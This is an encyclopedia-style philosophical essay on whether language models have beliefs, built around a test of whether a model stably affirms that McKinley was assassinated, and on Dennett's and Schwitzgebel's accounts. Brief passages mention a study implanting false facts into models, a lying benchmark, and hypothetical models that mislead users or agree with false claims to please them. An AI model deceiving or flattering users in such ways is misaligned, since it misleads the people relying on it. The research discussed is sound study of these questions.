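# Whether language models have beliefs

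## The question, and what it means for an answer to be stable

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such programs. Users naturally say that a chatbot thinks this or believes that. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally true, partly because they have long lacked an agreed account of what it takes for a human being to believe something. Language models also raise a new difficulty. Until recently, anything that could answer questions in fluent prose also had a body, a past and a stake in the world, so nobody had to decide which of these are necessary for belief.

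In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for asking whether language models have beliefs. People explain one another's behaviour mainly by beliefs and desires, and it is worth knowing whether the same explanations work for chatbots or are only an elaborate metaphor. One important view explains harm in terms of whether desires are satisfied, so a being with beliefs and desires may be one that people can wrong, though it may also need to be conscious. Much of the worry about dangerous AI also assumes systems that have goals and beliefs about how to reach them.

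Whether language models can lie also depends on whether they have beliefs, since lying is usually defined as asserting what one believes to be false. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), MASK, a test of lying in language models, is explicitly based on the premise that models have beliefs a tester can elicit. A false statement from a model without beliefs would not be a lie, though it may do just as much damage.

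### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units, with a number, called a weight, on each connection between them. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example "To be or not to", after which "be" might get the highest probability. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Because this choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

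Training sets a model's weights in two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights over trillions of words of text so that the network gets better at predicting each next token. The resulting network can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In posttraining, developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then on people's rankings of its outputs, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The familiar assistant that results is a persona, meaning a character that the model's outputs consistently express.

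In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed. The content of the context window changes from one conversation to the next. This is the text that the network takes as input: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the replies so far. The network's activations, its temporary patterns of internal activity, change with that text. A model together with the particular text in its context window is an instance, so two people using the same chatbot at the same moment are dealing with one model and two instances. There is disagreement about which of these could have beliefs. Chalmers, for example, argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to something tied to the thread of a conversation and distinct from both the abstract model and the hardware.

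Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a system cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. The argument ignores posttraining, which optimises the network for something other than prediction, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. For example, natural selection shaped people for reproduction, but people can also do algebra. But the failure of this argument is not evidence that models have beliefs. Good performance on a test is only defeasible evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure.

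### Belief and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. Believing something need not involve doubt, faith or even attention, since at any given moment people are not thinking about most of what they believe. What a person believes is a proposition, the content a sentence expresses. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing, wanting or intending. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person fears that it will rain and another hopes that it will.

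Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of states such as beliefs and desires. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) gives the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. Asking whether language models have beliefs means asking whether this practice, or some part of it, extends to them.

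Unlike a belief, knowledge can't be false. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief, and although philosophers have criticised that analysis since the 1960s, most still treat knowing as a kind of believing. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, chose "belief" over "knowledge" partly because beliefs can be false, and partly because they wanted to study the beliefs *of* models rather than the knowledge *in* them. An encyclopaedia, for example, contains knowledge for its readers but has no beliefs of its own.

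Understanding is harder to separate from belief. A small child may learn to say "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what a doctor is. Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who borrowed the example from Daniel Dennett, suggested that at some point on the way to an adult's understanding, it is best to say that the child half believes it. The doubt about language models is deeper, because some critics deny that their words mean anything at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that a system trained only on text never encounters the connection between language and the world, and so cannot learn meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a speaker can refer to a person she knows almost nothing about, because her use of the name traces back through other speakers to that person. They suggest that a model might inherit reference in the same way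 from the people whose writing it learned from. If the critics are right, a model's sentences express nothing that it could believe, so the question of whether it believes them does not arise.

Accounts of belief differ on whether consciousness matters. An account that looks only at outward behaviour can leave open whether a model is conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, counts conscious experience, along with actual and potential behaviour, among the facts that determine what someone believes. On a view like his, whether a model has any experience may affect whether it has beliefs.

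### An example, and seven kinds of query

Suppose a tester asks a language model twenty questions, each in a fresh conversation, about William McKinley, the American president killed by an anarchist in 1901. Every time, the model affirms that McKinley was assassinated. The sentence "McKinley was assassinated" comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who used it in the story of an old woman, Mrs. T, to argue that a repeated sentence need not express a belief.

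The interesting property is stable endorsement, which means affirming a proposition, and what plainly follows from it, across varied queries. Asking a model the same question twenty times would show little more than a fixed response to one string of words. Seven kinds of variation in the queries matter.

| Kind of query | Example | Response that fits the proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Was McKinley assassinated? | Yes |
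| Paraphrase | Did an assassin kill President McKinley? | Yes |
| Negation | Is it false that McKinley was assassinated? | No |
| Translation | Fiel McKinley einem Attentat zum Opfer? | Ja |
| Consequence | Was McKinley alive in 1905? | No |
| Use in a task | Sort the presidents who died in office by cause of death | McKinley appears under assassination |
| Challenge | I'm sure McKinley died of pneumonia. | The model keeps to its answer and corrects the user |

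Negating a question exposes a model that answers yes to everything. However, current models also have difficulty with negation itself. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that models which had answered a question correctly often gave the same answer after a "not" was added.

Translation tests whether a model's answer depends on the proposition or on the English words. A model can give the same wrong answer in English and German, so the score in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) counts only correct English judgements that stay the same after translation. A perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, so *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) uses a statistical test to separate gains in consistency from gains in accuracy. Accuracy in each language could explain consistency on a fact as well known as McKinley's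 death, because a model that had learned it separately from English and German text would pass the translation test.

Most consequences worth asking about depend on more than one proposition, so a question about them tests several propositions together. Hase and colleagues paired "A viper is a vertebrate" with "A viper has a brain", an inference that takes only a little biology. The question about 1905 also depends on the date of McKinley's death, which "McKinley was assassinated" does not include. A model that is quite firm about the assassination could still get the question wrong because it lacks the date. "Did McKinley die of natural causes?" can be answered from the assassination alone.

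The last two kinds come from attempts to tell belief from parroting. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in models, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and looked for signs of the false temperature in the results. They also had a second model argue against the implanted fact over four turns of conversation. In the McKinley example, the user has to contradict the model without offering evidence. A rational believer might well give way to good evidence, so holding firm against it would, if anything, be evidence against belief.

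Twenty affirmations in a row do not prove that the model would keep affirming the proposition. If it had a 90 per cent chance of affirming it on each query, independently of the rest, it would still affirm it all twenty times in about 12 per cent of such tests, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The example therefore also assumes that the answers would stay the same if the tester kept asking. Even then, the share of affirmative answers is not a degree of belief, which is a number from 0 to 1 expressing how strongly someone believes a proposition. Millière and Buckner report that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street object to estimating confidence from repeated trials, because the user's choice of temperature and sampling method distorts the result. Lowering the temperature typically makes the answers more uniform, even though the weights, and so what the model has learned, stay the same.

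### Repeating a sentence and endorsing a proposition

Someone who reads a sentence aloud says it without vouching for it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, illustrate this with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without our knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The standard explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence takes back what asserting the first half conveyed. But if a pupil, Robin, reads "It is raining" off a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, her remark isn't odd, because she never asserted that it was raining.

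Zheng and colleagues gave sentences of this kind to twelve models and asked whether what Robin said made sense. The models accepted the sentence more often when she was reading it aloud than when she was asserting it, by an average of 53 percentage points if they reasoned before answering and 40 if they didn't. For an ordinary, coherent sentence, the differences were only 6 and 15 points. So most of these models can tell reciting from asserting in a story about someone else, although their written reasoning suggests that they do so by recalling the textbook paradox and applying a rule. This doesn't show that their own statements are assertions. To assert something, a model would have to present itself as believing it, and the question at issue is whether there is anything there to believe it.

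Stable endorsement rules out the crudest kind of parroting because the queries vary. A system that had only the sentence "McKinley was assassinated", as Robin has only her worksheet, couldn't answer when the tester asked about 1905 or wanted the presidents sorted by cause of death. But stable endorsement doesn't establish belief, since it describes how a system answers questions and leaves open what produces the answers. A historian of astrology, for example, can say what a horoscope implies, reword it, translate it and defend it against an objector without believing any of it.

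### What each account has to explain

Philosophers have several accounts of what it takes to have a belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs that the best rational interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, react and infer in the ways typical of believing it. Functionalists define beliefs, like other mental states, by their causal role among inputs, other states and behaviour. Representationalists require the system to have an internal representation of the proposition and to use it in the right way. Eliminativists deny that beliefs, as folk psychology conceives them, exist.

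Some of these five positions are compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a functionalist can also be a representationalist, as Jerry Fodor was, or an interpretationist, as Dennett was. If eliminativism is true, nobody has beliefs, so even historians don't believe that McKinley was assassinated. It is therefore quite different from the narrower claim that people have beliefs and language models lack them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that earlier machines, such as thermostats and chess computers, counted as believers only on strongly dispositional theories of belief, and that language models might count as believers on more theories.

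The accounts also differ over how much a speaker's words can establish about belief. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, contrasts an intellectualist approach, on which sincerely endorsing a proposition is enough or nearly enough for believing it, with his own pragmatic approach, on which a believer must also live accordingly. His example is the proposition that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid. Someone may endorse it in every conversation and still be curt with the cashier. Talk and conduct are hard to separate in a language model because most of its behaviour is text. The closest thing to conduct in the McKinley example is the sorting task, where the model has to rely on the proposition while doing something else, though this is very limited compared with conduct in a human life.

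A defender of any of these accounts has to say whether the twenty affirmations make it true that the model believes McKinley was assassinated. The defender should also say which facts about the model make it true if they do, or, if they don't, what is missing and whether a twenty-first query could supply it.

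## Belief as what best predicts behaviour (the intentional stance)

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) holds that any system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, the model believes that McKinley was assassinated if the best overall way of predicting its behaviour includes supposing that it believes this. People can choose whether to use this strategy, but Dennett held that how well it works is an objective fact about the system, so belief isn't a matter of taste.

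### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

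From the intentional stance, one treats a system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For example, a chess player may expect a computer not to take her knight, because it would then lose a rook and doesn't want to. Hardly anyone could make the same prediction by tracing currents through the computer's chips.

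Dennett gave rules for deciding what a system ought to believe and want. It should believe the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will mostly involve true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because Jones told him and Jones is usually reliable. People should want the obvious things, such as food, comfort and survival, and strange desires need explaining too. One starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

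### When a pattern is real

One worry is that beliefs would then exist only for observers who can't predict behaviour from physics alone. Robert Nozick put this to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, and who no more need to attribute beliefs to people than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose Mrs Gardner tells her husband on the telephone to pick up some wine because he is bringing the boss to dinner. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating a vast number of events, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away. The Martian also won't see that the husband could have taken another route, or bought the wine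 in another shop, and still have arrived with it.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Imagine ten rows of ninety dots, coloured in alternating tens to form five black bars, with some dots then flipped at random. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way to describe it is to state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Identifying nine exceptions takes log₂ C(900, 9) ≈ 70 bits, and identifying 225 takes about 725, so in both cases this description is shorter. If half the dots are exceptions, identifying them takes about 895 bits, and stating the rule and the number of exceptions uses up the rest of the 900.

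He applied this to behaviour using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a single rule about their neighbours. One could in principle build a chess computer out of a few trillion such cells. An observer could use the rule to predict every cell perfectly, but to predict one chess move she would have to follow all those cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If she treats the arrangement as a chess player, she can often work out the likely move in her head. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but Dennett thought this acceptable given how much less calculation she has to do. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful and objective even though nobody could find one by cutting an object open.

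In the Game of Life the higher-level description only saves work, but *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) describes a fictional regularity that nobody can explain without talking about truth. A long copper wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing button *a* always makes the red light flash, and pressing button *b* always makes the green one flash. Scientists confirm this in billions of trials. Each press sends a string of bits down the wire, and the scientists can trace how any particular string leads to a flash. But they can't find anything that all the strings from button *a* share and that the strings from button *b* lack.

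Each box contains a computer with a large store of information about the world, and two programmers built these stores separately and in different languages. Button *a* makes box A send a sentence that is true according to its store, and button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence and checks it against its own store. It flashes red for a truth, green for a falsehood and amber for a string it can't interpret. The red strings are therefore alike in expressing truths. Someone who knows this can predict the response to a sentence that box A has never sent, without tracing the circuits.

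The queries about McKinley are a little like these strings. An English question, a German question and a request to sort some presidents share hardly any tokens, and the easiest way to say what connects the model's responses is to mention the proposition that McKinley was assassinated. The fable doesn't show that the boxes believe anything, though, because someone could accept that their messages are true or false and still call the boxes a pair of databases.

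### Applying the stance to McKinley

The tester begins by treating the model as a rational agent. Its training text contained many accounts of McKinley's death, so by Dennett's rule it should believe that McKinley was assassinated, provided that the fact bears on its interests. Posttraining suggests that the fact does, because a system trained to be helpful and honest ought to want to give users accurate answers. The tester has to attribute this desire as well as the belief, because a belief alone wouldn't predict that anyone says anything. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons, for instance asking a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it.

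The tester can use this belief and this desire to predict the fitting response to all seven kinds of query, if she adds a belief about the date for the question about 1905. She can also make predictions about requests that weren't on her list. If a student asks for a fact-check of an essay that says McKinley retired peacefully, the model should correct it. If a user wants a short story in which McKinley survives, the model should write that he lived, because it now has a different task, and it should go back to the assassination when the user asks what really happened. She can't predict the model's exact words this way. Dennett conceded that nobody can predict politicians' speeches word for word either, even when it is obvious which side they will take.

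The tester can't make these predictions just from knowing that the model predicts the next token. She can infer that it will probably produce a likely token, but not whether "yes" or "no" is the likely one. She could find out by calculating what the network does with the question. This would give her exact probabilities, and so would be more accurate than any attribution of belief, but it takes an enormous number of multiplications for each token, and she would have to start again for the next question.

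A simpler method is to predict the model's answer from what usually appears in its training text. Texts about McKinley's death usually state that he was assassinated, so the model will probably output that too. This works for the direct question, but the training text may contain nothing much like the student's essay. The tester then has to ask how a well-informed person who wanted to help the student would continue, which means she is still using the intentional stance, but applying it to an imagined writer.

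Someone who prefers the next-token description could say that this imagined writer is the only believer involved, and that the model merely produces what such a person would write. This would lead to the same predictions as saying that the model itself has beliefs. The ease of prediction is therefore good evidence that talk of belief captures a real pattern in the model's answers, but it shows that the model is a believer only if Dennett is right that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

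The intentional stance also shortens the description very little, or even lengthens it, if one considers only McKinley. Twenty yes-or-no answers take twenty bits to record, and describing a belief, a desire and a rational agent takes far more. The stance gives a shorter description overall because the same desire and the same assumption of rationality help to predict answers about thousands of other facts, each of which adds only one more belief. By Dennett's criterion, a system believes a proposition if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation of everything the system does. A perfect record on McKinley therefore wouldn't be enough for the model to have the belief if its other answers were chaotic.

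### Interpretationism about language models

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to language models. They say that a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it scores high enough on accuracy, power and tractability taken together. A hypothesis is powerful if it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently, and tractable if its predictions are easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to is tractable but has no power, since we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by watching whether it falls.

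In Lederman and Mahowald's main example, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. When the user asks what Lu is like, the model says that she does research, holds office hours and reads French. This is easy to predict if the model believes that Lu is a professor and has some general beliefs about professors. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. But Lederman and Mahowald accept that if a model contradicted itself in response to every question, an interpretationist would deny that it had any beliefs.

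Defenders of the intentional stance don't expect a better understanding of the network to undermine their case, just as neuroscience hasn't shown that people lack beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that methods which look for beliefs inside the network are so fragile that they need a basis in behaviour.

An interpretationist also has to decide whose behaviour to interpret. Simon Goldstein, in a comment on pauldfr's Substack, says that he and Harvey Lederman, like Chalmers, treat each conversation as its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs for the whole model, since different conversations may involve different personas. On this view, twenty fresh conversations in the McKinley test would be twenty agents who each answered one question,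 so the test would show that they agree but would show little about how steady any of them is. To test one agent, the tester would have to put all her queries in a single conversation, where the model could copy its earlier answers.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, without relying on a theory of what belief is. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then add "holistic network assumptions", which are plausible links between mental capacities. If answering a question in this way takes knowledge, and knowing something involves believing it, then a model that answers the question about McKinley believes that he was assassinated.

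A sceptic will reply that the model "answers" only in the sense that a ticket machine does. Cappelen and Dever argue that such remarks about ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence. Part of their evidence is that someone who says it is three o'clock will usually retreat to 2:58 if pressed, whereas people who say that ChatGPT understood their question don't retreat in the same way. At most, this shows that they mean it literally. They could still be wrong, like the ancient thinker imagined by Lederman and Mahowald, who literally believed that apples want to fall.

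Cappelen and Dever are also more relaxed about errors. They use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and walk off in the middle of conversations, and adults remember things that never happened, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. An interpretationist can agree that occasional errors don't rule out beliefs, but can't ignore errors altogether, because each one makes attributing beliefs a less accurate way to predict the system.

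### The argument from newly invented names

Lederman and Mahowald have another argument, about meaning, against the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. A photocopy of the name "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the copy traces back to an author who used the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald think a defender of this view can explain most of what models write in a similar way, including sentences nobody has written before. The words come from human text, and training on intelligible text makes the model's output reliably intelligible.

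New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used the name for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier use. In a second case, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until it drew them.

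On a standard theory associated with Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a human could supply that intention when a language model introduces a new name. The people who rated the model's outputs in training seem not to be essential, since a model without that training could probably introduce names too. The developers may have intended the outputs to refer to things, but another team could have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user may have intended the new name to refer to someone, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. If readers supply the reference just by interpreting the text, then marks made by wind in sand would refer as well. It would be simpler to attribute the intention to the model itself, and Lederman and Mahowald take this to be some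 evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Other philosophers reject parts of this argument. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the intentions behind a model's design can give its outputs meaning. Lederman and Mahowald can resist this only by judging that two identical models would produce equally meaningful names even if their makers had different purposes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires certain intentions but deny that models have them, and conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to a milder view, that most model text is meaningful but the invented names aren't.

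The argument is therefore only as strong as the intuition that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. That intuition seems fairly weak, since a reader could work out whom the text describes even if the name referred to nobody. The argument also does not bear directly on the twenty affirmations, because "McKinley" is an old name that a photocopier could reproduce. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a language model is the kind of thing that can have beliefs.

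### Thermostats, ELIZA and quasi-belief

Many people think that interpretationism attributes beliefs to far too many things. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in front of him as an example. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, which it does. Dennett excluded the lectern because everyone already knew it wouldn't move, so treating it as a believer gave them no new predictive power.

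Dennett was more willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. He would grant it about half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold, but he pointed out how little content they have. If someone connected the same device to a water tank, its "too cold" would become "too empty". If engineers gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and the task of buying its own fuel, it would be much harder to move to another task, and its states would be more definitely about heat and that room. Dennett saw no single point at which such a device would start to have real beliefs. He thought the difference between a thermostat and a person was one of degree, though an enormous one.

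ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to turn a user's remarks into questions, is a better comparison for a language model because it also produced conversation. Lederman and Mahowald say that a person who talked to ELIZA for an hour might be convinced that it had beliefs, and would be wrong. Treating ELIZA as a table for looking up replies predicts more of its behaviour, including its mistakes, and is still simple enough to use. The case for beliefs therefore depends on how well the best available explanation predicts, and an impressed user may not have found that explanation. No equally simple description of a modern language model is known, but by this reasoning, finding one would weaken the case that the model has beliefs.

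Interpretationists can also restrict the view. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) borrow William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, a system has certain beliefs if it can be suitably interpreted as having them. On the supplemented version, certain background conditions must also hold. They attribute one such condition to Dennett, that the system's beliefs and desires must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. This would exclude thermometers. But Dennett was less strict in *True Believers*, where he called it a Sisyphean labour to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those that it is merely handy to treat as if they did.

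Which condition one adds matters a great deal. Dennett's leaves the conclusion about the McKinley example much the same, because the intentional stance does seem to predict better than the alternatives there. One could instead require consciousness, or the right kind of internal process, which would exclude a machine that found every reply in a gigantic look-up table. In either case the twenty affirmations are no longer enough to establish belief, and most of the disagreement is now about the extra condition. Someone who adds no condition can point out that attributing belief in this sense is quite a modest claim. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats beliefs and desires as less demanding than consciousness, and recommends greater caution about attributing consciousness to language models.

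Chalmers has proposed a way to use the intentional stance without deciding whether a system has genuine beliefs. A system quasi-believes a proposition if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing that proposition, whether or not it really does. He calls the approach quasi-interpretivism, because it borrows the interpretationist's criterion but applies it only to quasi-beliefs, quasi-desires and so on. It is meant to let people use familiar terms to explain and predict what AI systems do while they continue to disagree about minds. According to The Decoder, he argues that such explanations increasingly apply to AI systems as well as to people.

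The model in the McKinley example clearly quasi-believes that McKinley was assassinated. A critic who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs can agree, and attributing quasi-beliefs to a thermostat is not a problem either. A pure interpretationist will say that what Chalmers calls quasi-belief is just belief. For everyone else, whether the model has beliefs is still an open question.

### Many beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour

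Another objection is that behaviour never determines a single pair of beliefs and desires. Perhaps the model believes that McKinley was assassinated and wants to inform people. But it might believe that he died of pneumonia and want to mislead them. Or it might have no view about McKinley, believe that users like to hear that he was assassinated, and want to please them. All three interpretations predict that the model will say he was assassinated when asked directly how he died.

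Dennett's rules count against the deceiver interpretation. An interpreter who follows them starts with the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have, an approach philosophers call charity. The deceiver interpretation would need special explanations of how the model came to believe in the pneumonia when its training text contradicted this, and why it wants to mislead people about it. The interpretation is also needlessly complicated, because predicting what the deceiver will say requires first working out what an honest and well-informed model would say, and then adding a false belief and a bad motive that exactly cancel out.

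Millhouse (2021) suggests measuring this kind of complication by the length of the program needed to compute the interpretation. A physical system instantiates a pattern well if that program is short. An interpretation that brings in deception should need a longer program. But the length also depends on the programming language, and no language is uniquely right, so we can't use simplicity to choose between interpretations whose programs are close in length.

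Charity is less useful for ruling out a model that wants to please, because posttraining rewards answers that people rank highly and might be expected to produce that desire. The tester can instead look for a case where wanting to please and wanting to inform predict different answers. If a user insists that McKinley died of pneumonia, a model that wants to please has a reason to agree, while one that wants to inform has a reason to correct the user. The challenge query therefore helps show what the model wants as well as what it believes.

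The more behaviour we observe, the fewer interpretations usually fit it. Dennett borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two quite different ways of deciphering it will both make sense. He thought that competing interpretations of human beings were a negligible problem in practice, but in *Real Patterns* he allowed that more behaviour might not always rule them out. He imagined Brown and Jones, who predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella by attributing slightly different beliefs and desires to her. Each is usually right, and each treats the failures as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may have done just as well over the long run, and in that case Dennett held that no deeper fact makes either account the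 true one.

Two testers could disagree about a model that usually says McKinley was assassinated but backs down with some users. One might say the model believes he was assassinated but has lapses, while the other might say it believes only that this is the standard account. If both predicted its behaviour equally well, Dennett would say there was no fact about which of them was right. The second tester would have much less evidence if the model kept to its answer under challenge, as it does in the McKinley example.

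## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

For Dennett, whether a system has beliefs depends on how well people can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, agrees that belief doesn't depend on a system's inner workings, but he counts dispositions to feel as well as to act and reason. He calls this view superficialism because the brain or program matters only for the dispositions it produces.

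One of Schwitzgebel's examples is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, and won't wear them. She will feel revolted when she sees a pair, and will think less of the taste of a friend who buys some. He calls these behavioural, phenomenal (concerning conscious experience) and cognitive dispositions. Similarly, a person who believes that McKinley was assassinated will say that he was, feel surprised on reading that he died in his sleep, and infer that somebody killed him.

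In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its "dispositional stereotype." A believer has to match enough of the stereotype, but no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Some failures to match it have an excuse. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a thirsty guest, because he is stingy. Similarly, a model that writes that McKinley survived has an excuse if it was asked for a story in which he does, but not if it was writing a history essay. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can state a general rule for telling excuses from real failures, but it helps to ask whether the failure occurs only in a narrow range of situations.

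### Personality traits and schmelief

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. Psychologists might discover the brain mechanism that makes people extraverted, but a creature with the same dispositions and a different mechanism would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel also has a pragmatic argument. Suppose we used "belief" only for people with the usual inner architecture, and "schmelief" for people with the same dispositions but a different architecture. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone buying either of them a birthday present would want to know what they have in common, so we would need a third word that covered both. We would use that word nearly all the time, partly because we rarely know anything about the architecture of people we meet. Schwitzgebel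 suggests that "believe" has always had this broader meaning, or should have.

The argument is about which concept is most useful, and a scientist who studies mechanisms may have a use for the narrower one. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a blog post, Schwitzgebel accepted that there is a choice of terminology, but thought the concerns of people who attribute beliefs should decide it. The argument shows at most that an unusual architecture doesn't prevent a system from having beliefs, because Jordan differs from Trina only in architecture and feels the same revulsion. A language model may also differ from Trina in having no experiences.

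### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore introduces the term belief* for having the behavioural side of belief, whether or not the system is conscious. Cognitive dispositions also count if we can ultimately describe them in terms of behaviour. The term serves much the same purpose as Chalmers's quasi-belief, but Schwitzgebel lists conditions that a tester can check. The table applies these conditions to McKinley.

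| Condition for belief* | What it requires in the McKinley example | Queries that test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model consistently outputs the proposition, or something similar, when asked directly | It says that McKinley was assassinated | Direct question, paraphrase, translation |
| It frequently outputs the proposition, or text consistent with it, when this is relevant to another answer | It lists him under assassination when sorting presidents | Use in a task, consequence |
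| It rarely denies the proposition or what plainly follows from it, and rarely claims not to know | It doesn't say that the assassination is a myth, or that he died naturally | Negation, consequence, challenge |
| It commonly combines the proposition with others it believes*, and draws conclusions that matter to what it will write next | It combines the assassination with the date and treats him as dead by 1905 | Consequence, use in a task |
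| These dispositions are fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against the proposition | It corrects a user who merely insists on pneumonia | Challenge |

Asking the direct question twenty times would thoroughly test the first condition, but it wouldn't test the second. It also wouldn't test the fourth, because the model would never have to combine the assassination with anything else. It would provide little evidence about the fifth, since a model can give the same answer in twenty fresh conversations and still abandon it as soon as a user objects. The lying test in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether answers are consistent across related questions. This goes further than repeating one question, but it still mainly tests the first condition.

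A model can meet the fourth condition without stating the conclusion, because Schwitzgebel also accepts a state that makes the model more likely to state it later. Suppose a user asks the model to plan a biography of Theodore Roosevelt, McKinley's vice-president. The plan might not mention the assassination, but the chapters the model then writes should have Roosevelt taking office because McKinley had died. The tester can check this by reading the chapters, still without looking inside the network.

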